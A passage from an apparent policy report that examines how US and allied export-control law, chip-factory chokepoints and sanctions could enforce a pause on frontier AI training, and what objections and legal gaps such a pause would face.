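Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in both columns. But Huang claims that the controls would move China from slow growth to quick growth. If he is completely right, the comparison is between rental with slow growth and strict controls with quick growth, and the United States leads by a factor of five either way. On these figures, the backlash would have to be as large as he fears to cancel out the benefit of the controls by 2030, though it could do more damage after that.

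Denial could also make conflict more likely. The 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that China might move against Taiwan if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI using Taiwanese chips. An American pause would remove much of that motive, but Amodei's plan would not, because it lets American training continue.

### Chips are no longer a lasting bottleneck

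Better chips may not be what decides who builds the best AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from a London think tank, gives three reasons why chips are not a permanent chokepoint:

1. Demand for AI makes the controls hard to enforce. Smugglers reportedly send chips to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, and the profits attract more of them.
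2. Developers can improve their models without more computing, by making algorithms more efficient, designing models better and finding cheaper ways to run them. DeepSeek released a strong model despite the controls, for far less money than its US competitors.
3. Countries also compete on how quickly people put AI to use. Small models built for specific jobs can be valuable without the most advanced chips.

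Smuggling is a serious enforcement problem, but it also shows that buyers need the chips. The argument about adoption matters much less for a pause than for economic competition, because a pause lets people keep using existing models. The main threat to a pause is better methods that let developers train more capable models with fewer chips.

Huang goes further than Chatham House here. He told Patel that Anthropic had trained its Mythos model on a "fairly mundane" amount of computing that is abundant in China, though he gave no figure. He added that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them because it has plenty of electricity. Patel estimated that Huawei's 910C chip has a third to half of the H200's performance, so a developer would need two to three times as many. Using that many might be affordable if Chinese factories can make enough.

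Supporters of controls reply that better methods help whoever has the most chips. According to The Cairo Review, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in 2025 that DeepSeek "might become a closer competitor" if it had unlimited computing. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls appear to limit the computing available to Chinese companies. DeepSeek's success shows how far a company can get with less computing, but it might have got further with more.

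This reply is good if the aim is to keep the United States ahead, but poor if the aim is a pause. Huang thinks better computer science could still make algorithms ten times as efficient. A model that now takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days would then take 3,200. Companies with more chips would keep their lead, but many more organisations could build a model the pause was meant to prevent. A pause might slow this down, since developers often test new methods in large experiments, but nobody knows by how much.

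The strength of the leverage therefore depends on whether the computing needed for a dangerous model falls faster than governments can find and control chips. Chatham House would keep export controls and add limits on training compute, restrictions on how people use finished models, and checks on who rents frontier systems through the cloud, all coordinated with allies. Its objection is therefore mainly to relying on chip export controls alone.

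### Money and researchers would move to third countries

In March 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, asked supporters of a pause five questions, which Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause* reproduces. He assumes that the United States and China have already agreed to stop, and asks what conditions would have to be met before training could resume, who would decide that they had been met, and what would happen if the two governments disagreed.

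He then asks whether the United States would need capital controls to stop its investors from funding chip factories, data centres and AI laboratories in third countries, and whether it would have to revoke the passports of AI researchers and chip engineers or otherwise keep them at home. He points out that autocratic governments commonly use such measures, and he wants supporters to say how they would deal with that. Finally, he asks whether the agreement would really have to include every country that could host large data centres.

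Opponents of a pause were already making a version of this argument in 2023. They expected the researchers who cared least about safety to leave first, and governments outside the pause to welcome them. Others, they argued, could stay at home and train models secretly on rented computers abroad. The pausing countries would then have to lift the pause before those evading it caught up, whether or not AI could be made safe by then.

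The best reply is that researchers need chips wherever they go. A well-funded team that left California would still need tens of thousands of H100s for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and MIRI's coalition would refuse to supply them to a country that hadn't joined. MIRI and PauseAI would also answer yes to Ball's last question.

Revoking passports is extreme. A government can instead let its citizens travel but forbid them to work for or invest in certain foreign companies, as sanctions already do. Such a ban would not bind foreign researchers who went home. Huang claims that most researchers in the leading AI laboratories are Chinese. If so, an American pause without China could send some of the best of them to China, the country most able to use their skills. Under a joint pause they would face the same limits in China, though they could still go elsewhere.

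The reply also works only as long as training takes a lot of chips. If governments can keep chips away from a new laboratory, they can let researchers leave to join it without endangering the pause. If a few thousand chips are enough to build something dangerous, governments may have to choose between restricting people and giving up on the pause. Whether Ball or his opponents are right therefore depends on how many chips a newcomer could gather in a country outside the pause. MIRI expects the next developer to need a couple of years after a joint US–Chinese pause, but an influx of experienced researchers could shorten that time.

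### Worldwide licensing drives friendly buyers away

The United States came close to controlling chip exports worldwide in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attacked the plan in *Export Controls on AI Chips* shortly before the Biden administration issued it. According to ITIF, the draft would have placed no limits on 20 trusted countries but capped how many AI chips each of more than 140 others, including Israel, Singapore, India and Mexico, could import.

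ITIF expected Chinese companies to fill the orders that American ones had to refuse, and to win later sales as a result. It also thought the caps would be hard to administer. Suppose a country could import 25,000 chips a year and three American companies each wanted to sell it 10,000. Officials would have to decide whose sales to cut. If they set the cap too low for a friendly country, that country would buy the rest elsewhere. ITIF warned that many countries would choose China if told to choose between it and the United States, because only the United States was threatening to cut them off.

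Nobody has tested that prediction. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and rescinded it in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. The replacement rule requires licences for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Mueller sees such additions as part of a pattern, arguing that controls on computing can work only if they spread to ever more of the digital economy.

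A pause would have to cover more countries than controls aimed at China do, because a forbidden training run would be just as much of a problem in France or the United Arab Emirates. That wider reach makes ITIF's objection more serious. But a pause could let friendly countries buy any number of chips on condition that nobody uses them for forbidden training, and a bank or hospital that only wants to run existing models would lose very little. These countries would have to accept checks on their data centres, however, and some would resent them.

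ITIF proposes instead to control only the largest installations, those with 100,000 to 400,000 chips, which few companies can build and satellites can sometimes spot. An installation with 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, 30 times the limit in the Sanders–Casar bill. The approach would spare most friendly buyers, but it would suit only a pause with a very high threshold. ITIF also considers computing a poor measure of a model's risk and would prefer that regulators look at performance.

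Supporters of controls can answer that friendly buyers have few good alternatives. The Chinese government can steer its own companies towards Huawei, but Patel told Huang that in other countries, older Chinese chips would have to compete with Nvidia's latest ones. Huang countered that software and chip architecture matter more than the manufacturing process. But Nvidia is strong in both, so his point does not obviously favor its rivals.

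Buyers may want to reduce their dependence even before a good alternative exists. Chatham House describes US chip policy as so erratic that allies should be careful about relying on systems they do not control, and it sees the spread of national AI projects as a response. Those projects often still need American chips, so for now the countries behind them have little choice of supplier. ITIF's fear would come true once China could supply its own companies and still export large numbers of competitive AI chips.

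## How far US law reaches foreign companies and foreign-made chips

US export rules determine who may receive US-linked chips and, in some cases, what the owner may do with them. But they do not forbid a foreign company from training a large model on chips it lawfully owns. The US government could use existing law to keep new chips from developers who refused to pause. Stopping them from training on the chips they already have would probably take new legislation and, in practice, the help of foreign governments.

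### Where the authority comes from

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) lets the president control exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises that power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Cremean (2025) writes in *AI Export Controls* that Congress worded the act broadly so that agencies could apply it to new technologies, with China particularly in mind.

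ECRA covers exports from the United States, re-exports, and transfers within a foreign country. It binds both Americans and foreigners, but only when they deal in items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Much of the legal dispute is about which foreign-made goods BIS can bring within that phrase.

Mondaq, which republishes law firms' articles, lists four ways in which an item comes under the EAR:

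- Someone is exporting it from the United States.
- It is of US origin, wherever it is now.
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a set share of US content.
- It is foreign-made and is the "direct product" of certain US technology, software or equipment.

Only some sales subject to the EAR need a licence, depending on the kind of item, the country it is going to, the buyer and the intended use. A Taiwanese-made H100 is subject to the EAR in both Paris and Beijing, but only a sale to Beijing needs a licence.

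### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule is the main reason a chip made in Taiwan counts as US-linked. It covers goods that a foreign company makes directly with specified US technology or software. It also covers goods from a foreign factory if the factory, or a piece of equipment essential to production, is a product of such technology. A chip with no American parts can come under the EAR because the factory used an American etching machine.

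Versions of the rule differ in which American inputs, finished goods, and destinations or customers trigger them. The original 1959 version was narrow in all three respects. It applied to goods already under strict national-security controls and going to particular countries, and it caused little controversy for sixty years.

In 2020 the first Trump administration wrote a version for Huawei without the limit on the kind of product. Any foreign-made item could need a licence if the maker had used listed US technology or equipment and Huawei was the customer. BIS has since extended this approach to other companies on its Entity List of foreign parties to whom specified exports need a licence.

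BIS took action against Seagate, a hard drive maker incorporated in Ireland, for selling drives to Huawei without a licence. The drives were ordinary goods that Seagate could sell almost anywhere, and it could lawfully have the machines in Singapore that it used to coat the disks. But those machines were products of controlled US technology, so the drives needed a licence when Huawei was the buyer.

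The version of 7 October 2022 again limited the rule to certain products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts that BIS was adding controls on advanced computing chips and computers that contain them. The new direct product rule applied those controls to foreign-made chips going to China. BIS later extended the rule worldwide, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS kept the worldwide version when it revised its chip rules in November 2026. A covered chip also stays under the EAR after someone builds it into a foreign server, so a buyer cannot avoid the rule by having the server assembled in Taiwan or Mexico.

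Two further versions of the rule, covering the machines that make chips, followed in December 2024. Mondaq describes the first as covering certain advanced machines bound for Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. A foreign machine qualifies if its maker used controlled US technology, if it was built in a plant that depends on such technology, or if it contains something made in such a plant. Since modern chipmaking machines are full of chips, and most chip factories use some American equipment, few machines are likely to fall outside the rule. BIS told exporters to presume, until they have checked, that certain foreign machines containing even one chip are covered.

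The other December 2024 version, known as Footnote 5, covers a wider range of machines but applies only when one of 16 designated companies is involved in the deal or will put the machine into something it makes, buys or orders.

| Version | Foreign-made goods it covers | Destination or customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Goods under strict national-security controls | Listed countries |
| 2020, Huawei | Almost anything made with listed US technology or equipment | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
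| October 2022, chips | Advanced AI chips and computers containing them | China at first, now anywhere |
| December 2024, equipment | Specified advanced chipmaking machines | China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries |
| December 2024, Footnote 5 | A wider range of chipmaking machines | 16 designated companies |

The October 2022 version is the most useful for a pause. It already covers the right product and applies worldwide, so BIS would only have to change which destinations, buyers and uses need a licence.

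### When a small American part is enough

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product comes under the EAR if controlled US content makes up more than a set share of its value. The usual threshold is 25%, or 10% for countries under sanctions. Suppose a Japanese company builds a machine worth $10 million with $2 million of controlled American parts. The controlled share is 20%, so the rule would cover a sale to Iran but not one to Brazil.

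According to Mondaq, the December 2024 rules removed the US-content threshold, with some exclusions, for certain foreign chipmaking tools that contain an American chip and are going to an arms-embargoed country, Macau or a Footnote 5 company. A $20 American chip could therefore bring a $100 million machine under US law. Certain tools that a buyer will use to develop or produce particular advanced chips also generally have no threshold.

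The zero threshold gives a toolmaker a reason to remove every American part, but the toolmaker would also have to avoid the foreign direct product rule, because the replacement chips probably come from a factory with American equipment. Together, the two rules make it very hard to sell advanced tools to China without coming under US law. They have much less effect on a company that already has its AI chips, because it no longer needs the tools.

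### Restrictions on people, companies and market access

BIS can restrict what Americans do even when no American goods are involved. Since October 2022, US citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. An American engineer, for example, needs a licence to service a Dutch machine in such a factory. BIS revised these controls, along with those on equipment, in October 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

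The same approach could keep American researchers from joining training runs abroad during a pause, but Congress would probably have to amend ECRA. The law allows controls on Americans' activities only in connection with certain subjects, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Training a large AI model is not on the list, so without an amendment BIS would have to link each restriction to a subject that is. That would be difficult when the work is at an ordinary commercial laboratory in Paris or Toronto.

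BIS can use the Entity List to restrict named organisations by refusing the licences their suppliers need. The December 2024 rules added 140 entities, including Japanese, South Korean and Singaporean ones as well as Chinese, so an organisation can be listed even if it is based in a friendly country.

A listed company can try to avoid the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which automatically extended the restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed entities and would have covered tens of thousands of firms. BIS soon suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

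Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy statement in which BIS warned foreign companies that they could be added to the Entity List for training models for Chinese customers, if the models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That threat depends on the customer and the model's possible uses, but under a pause BIS could make a similar threat against anyone who trained above a limit. Being listed would hurt a developer that needed new chips every year much more than one that had just finished buying them.

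Treasury sanctions go further because they can cut a company off from American money as well as goods. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and have the Treasury freeze a company's US assets and forbid Americans to deal with it. A developer under sanctions would lose its American customers, investors and cloud providers, and foreign banks might stop serving it too. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", and a developer that gives its model away would probably argue that the exemption covers the model.

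The US government could also require any developer that sells AI services in the United States to certify that it follows the pause everywhere. No such requirement exists. The closest thing is a threat aimed at whole countries rather than developers. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of chip controls.

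### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which is still the closest anyone has come to controlling AI chips worldwide. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the country. Companies were given until 15 May 2025 to comply.

Eighteen close allies, such as Britain, Canada and Australia, faced almost no limits. Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia, could get no advanced chips. The rest of the world was in between. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets out the limits for this middle group:

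- A company could import about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence.
- A country could receive up to 50,000 H100-equivalents in total from 2025 to 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with Washington.
- Data-centre operators could exceed these caps if they met strict security and reporting standards, but could not build the very largest data centres in much of the world.
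- A large cloud company with trusted status could put at most 7% of its AI computing in any one of these countries, and at most 25% in the whole group.

These limits are too generous for a pause. In 90 days, 1,700 H100s deliver about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is five times the ban threshold of Scher and colleagues and about half the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and the company could run them for longer or buy more the next year. A country's 50,000 chips would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For reasons unrelated to a pause, Carnegie proposed cutting the licence-free amount to about 300 H100-equivalents, which is almost exactly the number needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. Even with that cut, the United States and its closest allies could have trained models of any size.

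The rule was more radical on finished models. It controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, nobody could export such weights to an arms-embargoed country. Elsewhere outside the United States, only companies headquartered in the 18 allied countries could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, were exempt.

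BIS also wrote a foreign direct product rule for model weights. The rule treated a model as a product of the US-linked chips used to train it, so BIS claimed authority over some models that foreign companies trained abroad. That is a much larger claim than authority over the chips. If courts accepted it, a pause could forbid a foreign developer to export or transfer a model trained above the limit. The BIS rule would not have stopped the training, though, and a developer could have escaped it by publishing the weights.

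The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply. BIS cited the burden on companies, harm to American innovation, and tension with countries given "second-tier" status, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The rule nevertheless remained legally in place, and in mid-2026 Miller & Chevalier (2026) still described it as unenforced but not formally rescinded. Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release announcing the change was itself a "rule" under the law. The formal rescission that November removed the country tiers and the controls on weights.

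A president who wanted worldwide chip licensing for a pause could therefore probably introduce it without waiting for Congress. The next president could drop it just as easily, so a foreign developer that expected the rule to last only two years might keep its researchers together and wait.

### Owning a chip and using it

Export controls mostly apply when an item changes hands or crosses a border. In May 2025, after BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a lawyer's Mondaq article, *Throwing Away The Toaster*, concluded that companies could put chips they already owned or had lawfully obtained "to any purpose", including renting them out to train AI for Chinese customers.

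The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can limit the use of chips it has yet to license. An end-use control makes a sale depend on what the buyer plans to do, and a licence can carry conditions that continue after delivery. In January 2026, BIS required applicants for licences to sell certain chips to China to show that the buyer would screen its customers and block unauthorised remote users. Applicants also had to list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places. Under a pause, BIS could add a condition that nobody may use the chips for a training run above the limit.

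Chips already abroad are harder for US law to reach. Some products need a new software key periodically, such as when an annual contract is renewed. Since December 2024, BIS has treated each key as a new export of the hardware or software it unlocks, so it could require a licence for the next key even if the original sale needed none. A developer could avoid this by switching to open-source software that needs no key, and frontier developers have the engineers to do so.

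The Remote Access Rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts foreign data centres that rent computing to Chinese companies, including on chips the data centres already have. BIS counts a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a new "transfer" of the chip within the country, even though the chip has not moved or changed owners. If that theory is sound, BIS could write a similar rule that counts starting a forbidden training run as a transfer, which would give it a legal claim against a foreign developer without any new statute.

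There are good reasons to doubt the theory. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. A developer training its own model on its own chips would have an even better argument against the theory than a company renting chips out, since it provides no computing capacity to anyone else.

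BIS has come closest to forbidding the use of chips in its guidance of 13 May 2025 on Huawei's Ascend processors. The guidance rests on General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, which forbids people to deal in an item when they know it was made or supplied in violation of the rules. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), BIS reasoned that the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D were likely developed or made in violation of US controls. Anyone who uses one, in the United States or abroad, therefore risks breaking the law. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists prison, fines and the loss of export privileges among the possible penalties.

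The guidance applies to existing chips, even without a new sale. But the supposed offence is in how the chip was made, regardless of the size of the training run, so BIS cannot extend the argument to an H100 that Nvidia sold lawfully to a French company.

### Objections under international and American law

International law normally lets a country regulate what happens on its territory, what has substantial effects there, and what its own nationals do abroad. Under the protective principle, a country may also regulate some foreign conduct that threatens its security. The foreign direct product rule depends heavily on this principle when a Taiwanese company sells a Taiwanese-made product to a customer in a third country.

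Critics accept that this can justify controls on weapons or on a short list of dangerous technologies. They object to the Huawei version because it also covers old laptops, cars and robot vacuum cleaners, which nobody considers a threat. The United States also suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for Chinese concessions on rare earth exports, and critics question whether a restriction that can be traded away is essential to security. International tribunals let governments judge their own security needs but can examine whether they do so in good faith. A World Trade Organization panel took that approach in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia.

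A pause that covered only AI chips would be easier to defend, since it would concern a specific danger. It would also help if the United States had stopped its own developers first, because it could then hardly be accused of protecting their business. But most of the companies the pause restricted would be in countries that had done nothing hostile to the United States. Their governments might not believe that an ordinary training run threatened American security, particularly if they did not share the US government's fear of superintelligence.

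These governments would have trouble getting a binding ruling. The International Court of Justice could hear a case only if the United States agreed. A country could win before a World Trade Organization panel, but the United States could then appeal to a body that has no judges because the United States has blocked their appointment. These governments could still retaliate or refuse to enforce American rules, and a pause would need their cooperation more than a favourable judgment.

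American courts are a smaller obstacle. Cremean finds that they generally uphold the government's decisions on exports. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo*, a federal appeals court read ECRA broadly enough to let BIS list a Chinese textile company over alleged human rights abuses, although the part of the act on the list mainly mentions security threats. A company could still argue that Congress never meant to give BIS control over computing worldwide. ECRA discourages controls that the United States imposes alone, and under the act they should protect specific security and foreign policy interests. Officials should also consider the effect on American technological leadership, which an administration that wanted a pause would have to weigh against the danger it was trying to prevent.

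### What a pause could use and what Congress would have to add

| Aim | Existing power | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep new AI chips from developers who will not stop | Worldwide licensing under ECRA | Little, as the AI Diffusion Rule suggests |
| Forbid large training runs on newly sold chips | End-use controls and licence conditions | A BIS rule that sets the limit |
| Forbid large training runs on chips already abroad | The disputed theory that a new use is a transfer | Clear authority from Congress |
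| Keep Americans from helping foreign training runs | Controls tied to weapons and foreign military or intelligence services | Authority that covers AI training |
| Stop American developers from training anywhere | Export licences for their foreign data centres | A statute that also covers training at home |
| Shut foreign developers out of the US market | Sanctions under IEEPA, after an emergency declaration | A statute, if the condition is to be permanent |
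| Inspect foreign data centres | Licence conditions that the owner accepts | Consent from the host government |

ECRA is an export law, so it gives BIS no general power to stop a company in California from training a model in California. A pause that relied on ECRA alone would restrict foreigners but not Americans. To bind developers at home, Congress would have to pass something like the Sanders–Casar bill. The same bill could easily give BIS the authority it lacks over Americans abroad and over the use of installed chips.

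A new statute could settle whether a foreign training run is illegal under American law, but it could not give American inspectors the right to enter a data centre in another country.

### Three training runs

Suppose Congress has banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States but has not addressed runs abroad. Three developers each have about 32,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and want to train above the limit.

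An American developer that plans to use a new data centre in the United Arab Emirates needs a licence to send the chips there, because the Biden administration extended its chip controls to much of the Middle East in 2023. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries subject to this requirement before the November 2026 rule added five more. BIS can refuse the licence or make it conditional on the developer staying below the limit.

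If the chips are already in place and the licence has no such condition, BIS can still hold up further shipments, but it has no clear rule against the training itself. Congress can close this gap more easily than any other by forbidding American companies to exceed the limit wherever they train. The company's executives and most of its money are in the United States, and international law readily accepts a country's authority over its own nationals. The company could try to hand the project to a partner in the Emirates, but the partner would then have to run the data centre without American staff or new American chips, though it would keep the chips it already had.

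A French developer with no Chinese owner may train a model of any size in France. Its Nvidia H100s are subject to the EAR, but France is not on the list of countries to which exporting the chips requires a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule would not have stopped it either, because France was one of the 18 favoured allies.

BIS could add France to the licensing list under the November 2026 rule's procedure for adding countries. That would cut off new chips but leave the 32,000 already in the data centre. The export ban in Sanders's data-centre bill has the same limitation. BIS could also put the company on the Entity List and refuse new software keys, or the president could impose sanctions. These measures might well persuade a company that rents American cloud computing, sells to American customers or plans to buy a larger cluster next year, but they would be less likely to persuade one that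 expected to build superintelligence with the chips it had.

If the company carried on, the United States would need the French government to stop it, because American officials cannot search the building or cut off its power. French authorities can do both if French law gives them grounds.

US law is strictest for a Chinese developer that uses Huawei chips, since Huawei is on the Entity List and the guidance on its Ascend chips applies to anyone who uses them. But the developer may have no American staff, suppliers or assets for the US to act against, and the Chinese government is unlikely to punish a company for following its policy of using domestic chips. The threat of penalties matters mainly to companies outside China that might otherwise buy or rent Ascend chips.

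The United States can still make it harder for Huawei to produce the next batch. The December 2024 rules restrict the machines that Chinese factories need and add a control on high-bandwidth memory. BIS also requires foreign chip factories to check whose designs they are making. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that BIS tightened these checks after chips made by TSMC reached Huawei and BIS found that Chinese buyers could use shell companies and intermediary design firms to get around the controls.

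CSIS adds that American authority over foreign goods depends on American technological superiority. The foreign direct product rule depends on it directly, because the rule applies only if the maker used US technology, software or equipment. A Chinese factory that replaced all of these would make chips outside the rule, and the United States would lack even a legal claim to them.

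## How much control comes with the location of chip factories

Most AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, where American officials cannot enter a plant or hold back a shipment unless the Taiwanese government agrees. US law still applies to those factories, because the United States can punish a company that ships chips in violation of its rules. But only the local government can station inspectors at a plant, count the chips that leave, and close the plant if necessary. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan could also cut off the chips, whatever the Taiwanese and US governments wanted. Moving factories to Arizona would give the United States more physical control and make it less exposed to a blockade, but would change its legal authority very little.

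### Who can give orders at each step

| Production step | Who can give a direct order | Washington's hold without that government's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | United States | Not needed |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands | American parts and technology in ASML's machines |
| Other chipmaking machines | United States, Japan | American parts and technology in Japanese machines |
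| Chemicals and other materials | Japan, for several key ones | Probably little |
| Wafer fabrication | Taiwan | American machines, software and customers |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, for most of it | American machines, and US rules on foreign-made memory |
| Packaging | Taiwan, for most of it | American customers and some American machines |

The US government can control most AI chips through the companies that design them, without involving the factory. TSMC builds Nvidia's chips to order, and Nvidia decides who gets them, so the US can keep an H100 from a buyer by directing Nvidia, which is based in California, not to supply it, even if the Taiwanese government objects. The factory matters more when a foreign company brings its own design. If a French or Indian firm asked TSMC to make a training chip, the US would have to use its control over the American machines and software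 in TSMC's plants, or persuade Taiwan to refuse the order.

Washington could also tell American toolmakers to stop supplying and servicing a foreign factory. This would probably disrupt TSMC badly, but the plants that make its AI chips also make chips for phones and ordinary servers, many of them for American companies. This power would let American officials stop production, but not count wafers or check who receives the chips.

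South Korea's memory makers are in a similar position. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* notes that the December 2024 US rules restrict Korean high-bandwidth memory even when a company sells it from South Korea, with a possible exemption if Seoul adopts equivalent controls.

In July 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports to South Korea of fluorinated polyimide, hydrogen fluoride and related chemicals used in chipmaking. Japanese firms responded by moving production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so its controls did not cover goods made abroad. Moving an advanced chip factory would take a company much longer, but it could happen during a long pause.

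### Why two governments can control ASML's machines

ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands, so it needs a Dutch licence to export them. The US claim to control these exports depends on the machines' American components. ASML's subsidiary Cymer, based in San Diego, develops the light source, and other parts also come from the United States.

At first that claim was too weak. During Donald Trump's first term, ASML was due to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a commentary in a pro-Trump newsletter, says the machine's American content was below the legal threshold, so the US government could not simply block the sale. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and US officials showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment. The licence lapsed and the machine was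 never shipped. Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* dates the Dutch bar on EUV sales to China to 2019.

The US government strengthened its claim with the December 2024 rules, under which a single chip can be enough to bring certain foreign machines under US law. But the rules exempted shipments from countries with comparable controls, including the Netherlands and Japan. In practice, the Dutch government therefore decides on ASML's exports, though the US government could withdraw the exemption if it disliked those decisions.

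The same happened with older lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The United States first required its own licence for two of ASML's models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In September 2024 ASML said that the Dutch government would take over the licensing because it had updated its rules. Amuse on X treats this as proof that pressure and negotiation work without a new law, though the Dutch aligned their rules after the United States had already claimed jurisdiction over the machines.

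Even without claiming jurisdiction over the whole machine, the US government could restrict its parts. It could, for instance, forbid Cymer to supply light sources for machines going to a particular customer. ASML would then have to give up the sale or find another supplier, which for EUV would probably take years.

Refusing to sell new machines does little about the machines already in factories. TSMC could keep making AI chips with the EUV machines it has.

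### Spare parts and servicing

Chipmaking machines need far more maintenance than the chips they produce. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron, the largest Japanese toolmaker, keep engineers at their customers' factories full time to calibrate machines, replace parts and fix faults. For example, a DUV machine needs a new laser when the old one wears out.

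American toolmakers are not allowed to do this work in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still can. Some experts quoted by ChinaTalk think all these machines would stop working within a year if the two companies withdrew.

That estimate may be too high. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese, and Chinese factories could hire them. Parts would be harder to replace, though Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply light sources, and unauthorised copies of parts are common in the industry. ChinaTalk admits that nobody knows how this would turn out. A lithography veteran quoted by Hindustan Times said the machines might end up with Shanghai Aishengna, a would-be Chinese competitor, which could take them apart to learn how they work.

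Control over servicing is useful for a pause because it affects existing factories within months. But it can only limit the supply of new chips, because an H100 already in a data centre doesn't depend on servicing by ASML.

### What allied governments can order under their own law

The countries with the factories have much narrower export laws than the United States. Most allied export control systems grew out of international agreements to stop the spread of weapons. The main agreement for civilian technology with military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement. It needs the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years to add an item. Its founding document also rules out measures aimed at a particular state.

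Allies can act alone, however. CSIS compares four kinds of control:

- **Lists of controlled goods.** All the allies it surveys can require licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines. The Netherlands did so for machines in June 2023 under Article 9 of the EU's export regulation, which allows national controls for public security or human rights. Japan used a 1949 trade law to control 23 types of equipment.
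- **Lists of restricted customers.** EU countries have none and must use sanctions instead. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have them, but with a narrower scope than the US Entity List. Japan's covers organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.
- **Controls on how a buyer uses goods.** These generally apply only to weapons of mass destruction and military uses.
- **Controls on services.** Under their export laws, allies restrict these only for weapons of mass destruction. South Korea and Taiwan also have separate laws that keep companies and engineers from passing chip technology to China.

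No US ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. China has been building one, and CSIS reports that Beijing can now target export controls at particular countries and apply them outside China.

These laws would work fairly well for controlling chip exports during a pause. Taiwan could require a licence for all AI chip exports, whatever the destination, without having to single out China. Taiwan would find it harder to refuse a licence on the grounds that the buyer planned a very large training run, unless it treated such a run as a weapons or military matter. Like Congress, allied parliaments would have to pass separate limits on training in their own countries.

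### How Dutch and Japanese controls came into line

The United States issued broad controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022, then asked the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Both announced plans in March 2023. Japan began enforcing its controls in July and the Netherlands in September.

Chinese factories used the delay to stock up. According to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS, Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, and most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan. If a pause took a year to negotiate, developers could stock up on AI chips in the same way.

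The allied controls were also weaker than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told a Senate committee in February 2023 that the reported deal left Dutch and Japanese citizens free to help advanced Chinese factories. It did not restrict named customers or stop companies from supplying Chinese toolmakers. Japan also decided not to refuse licences by default, whereas the United States generally does so for controlled chips going to China.

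CSIS concludes that a lack of legal authority does not fully explain the delay, because both governments used laws they already had. They may have lacked the will, or Washington may have handled the diplomacy badly. Either problem could return under a pause, and new powers would not solve it.

### A bill to force closer alignment

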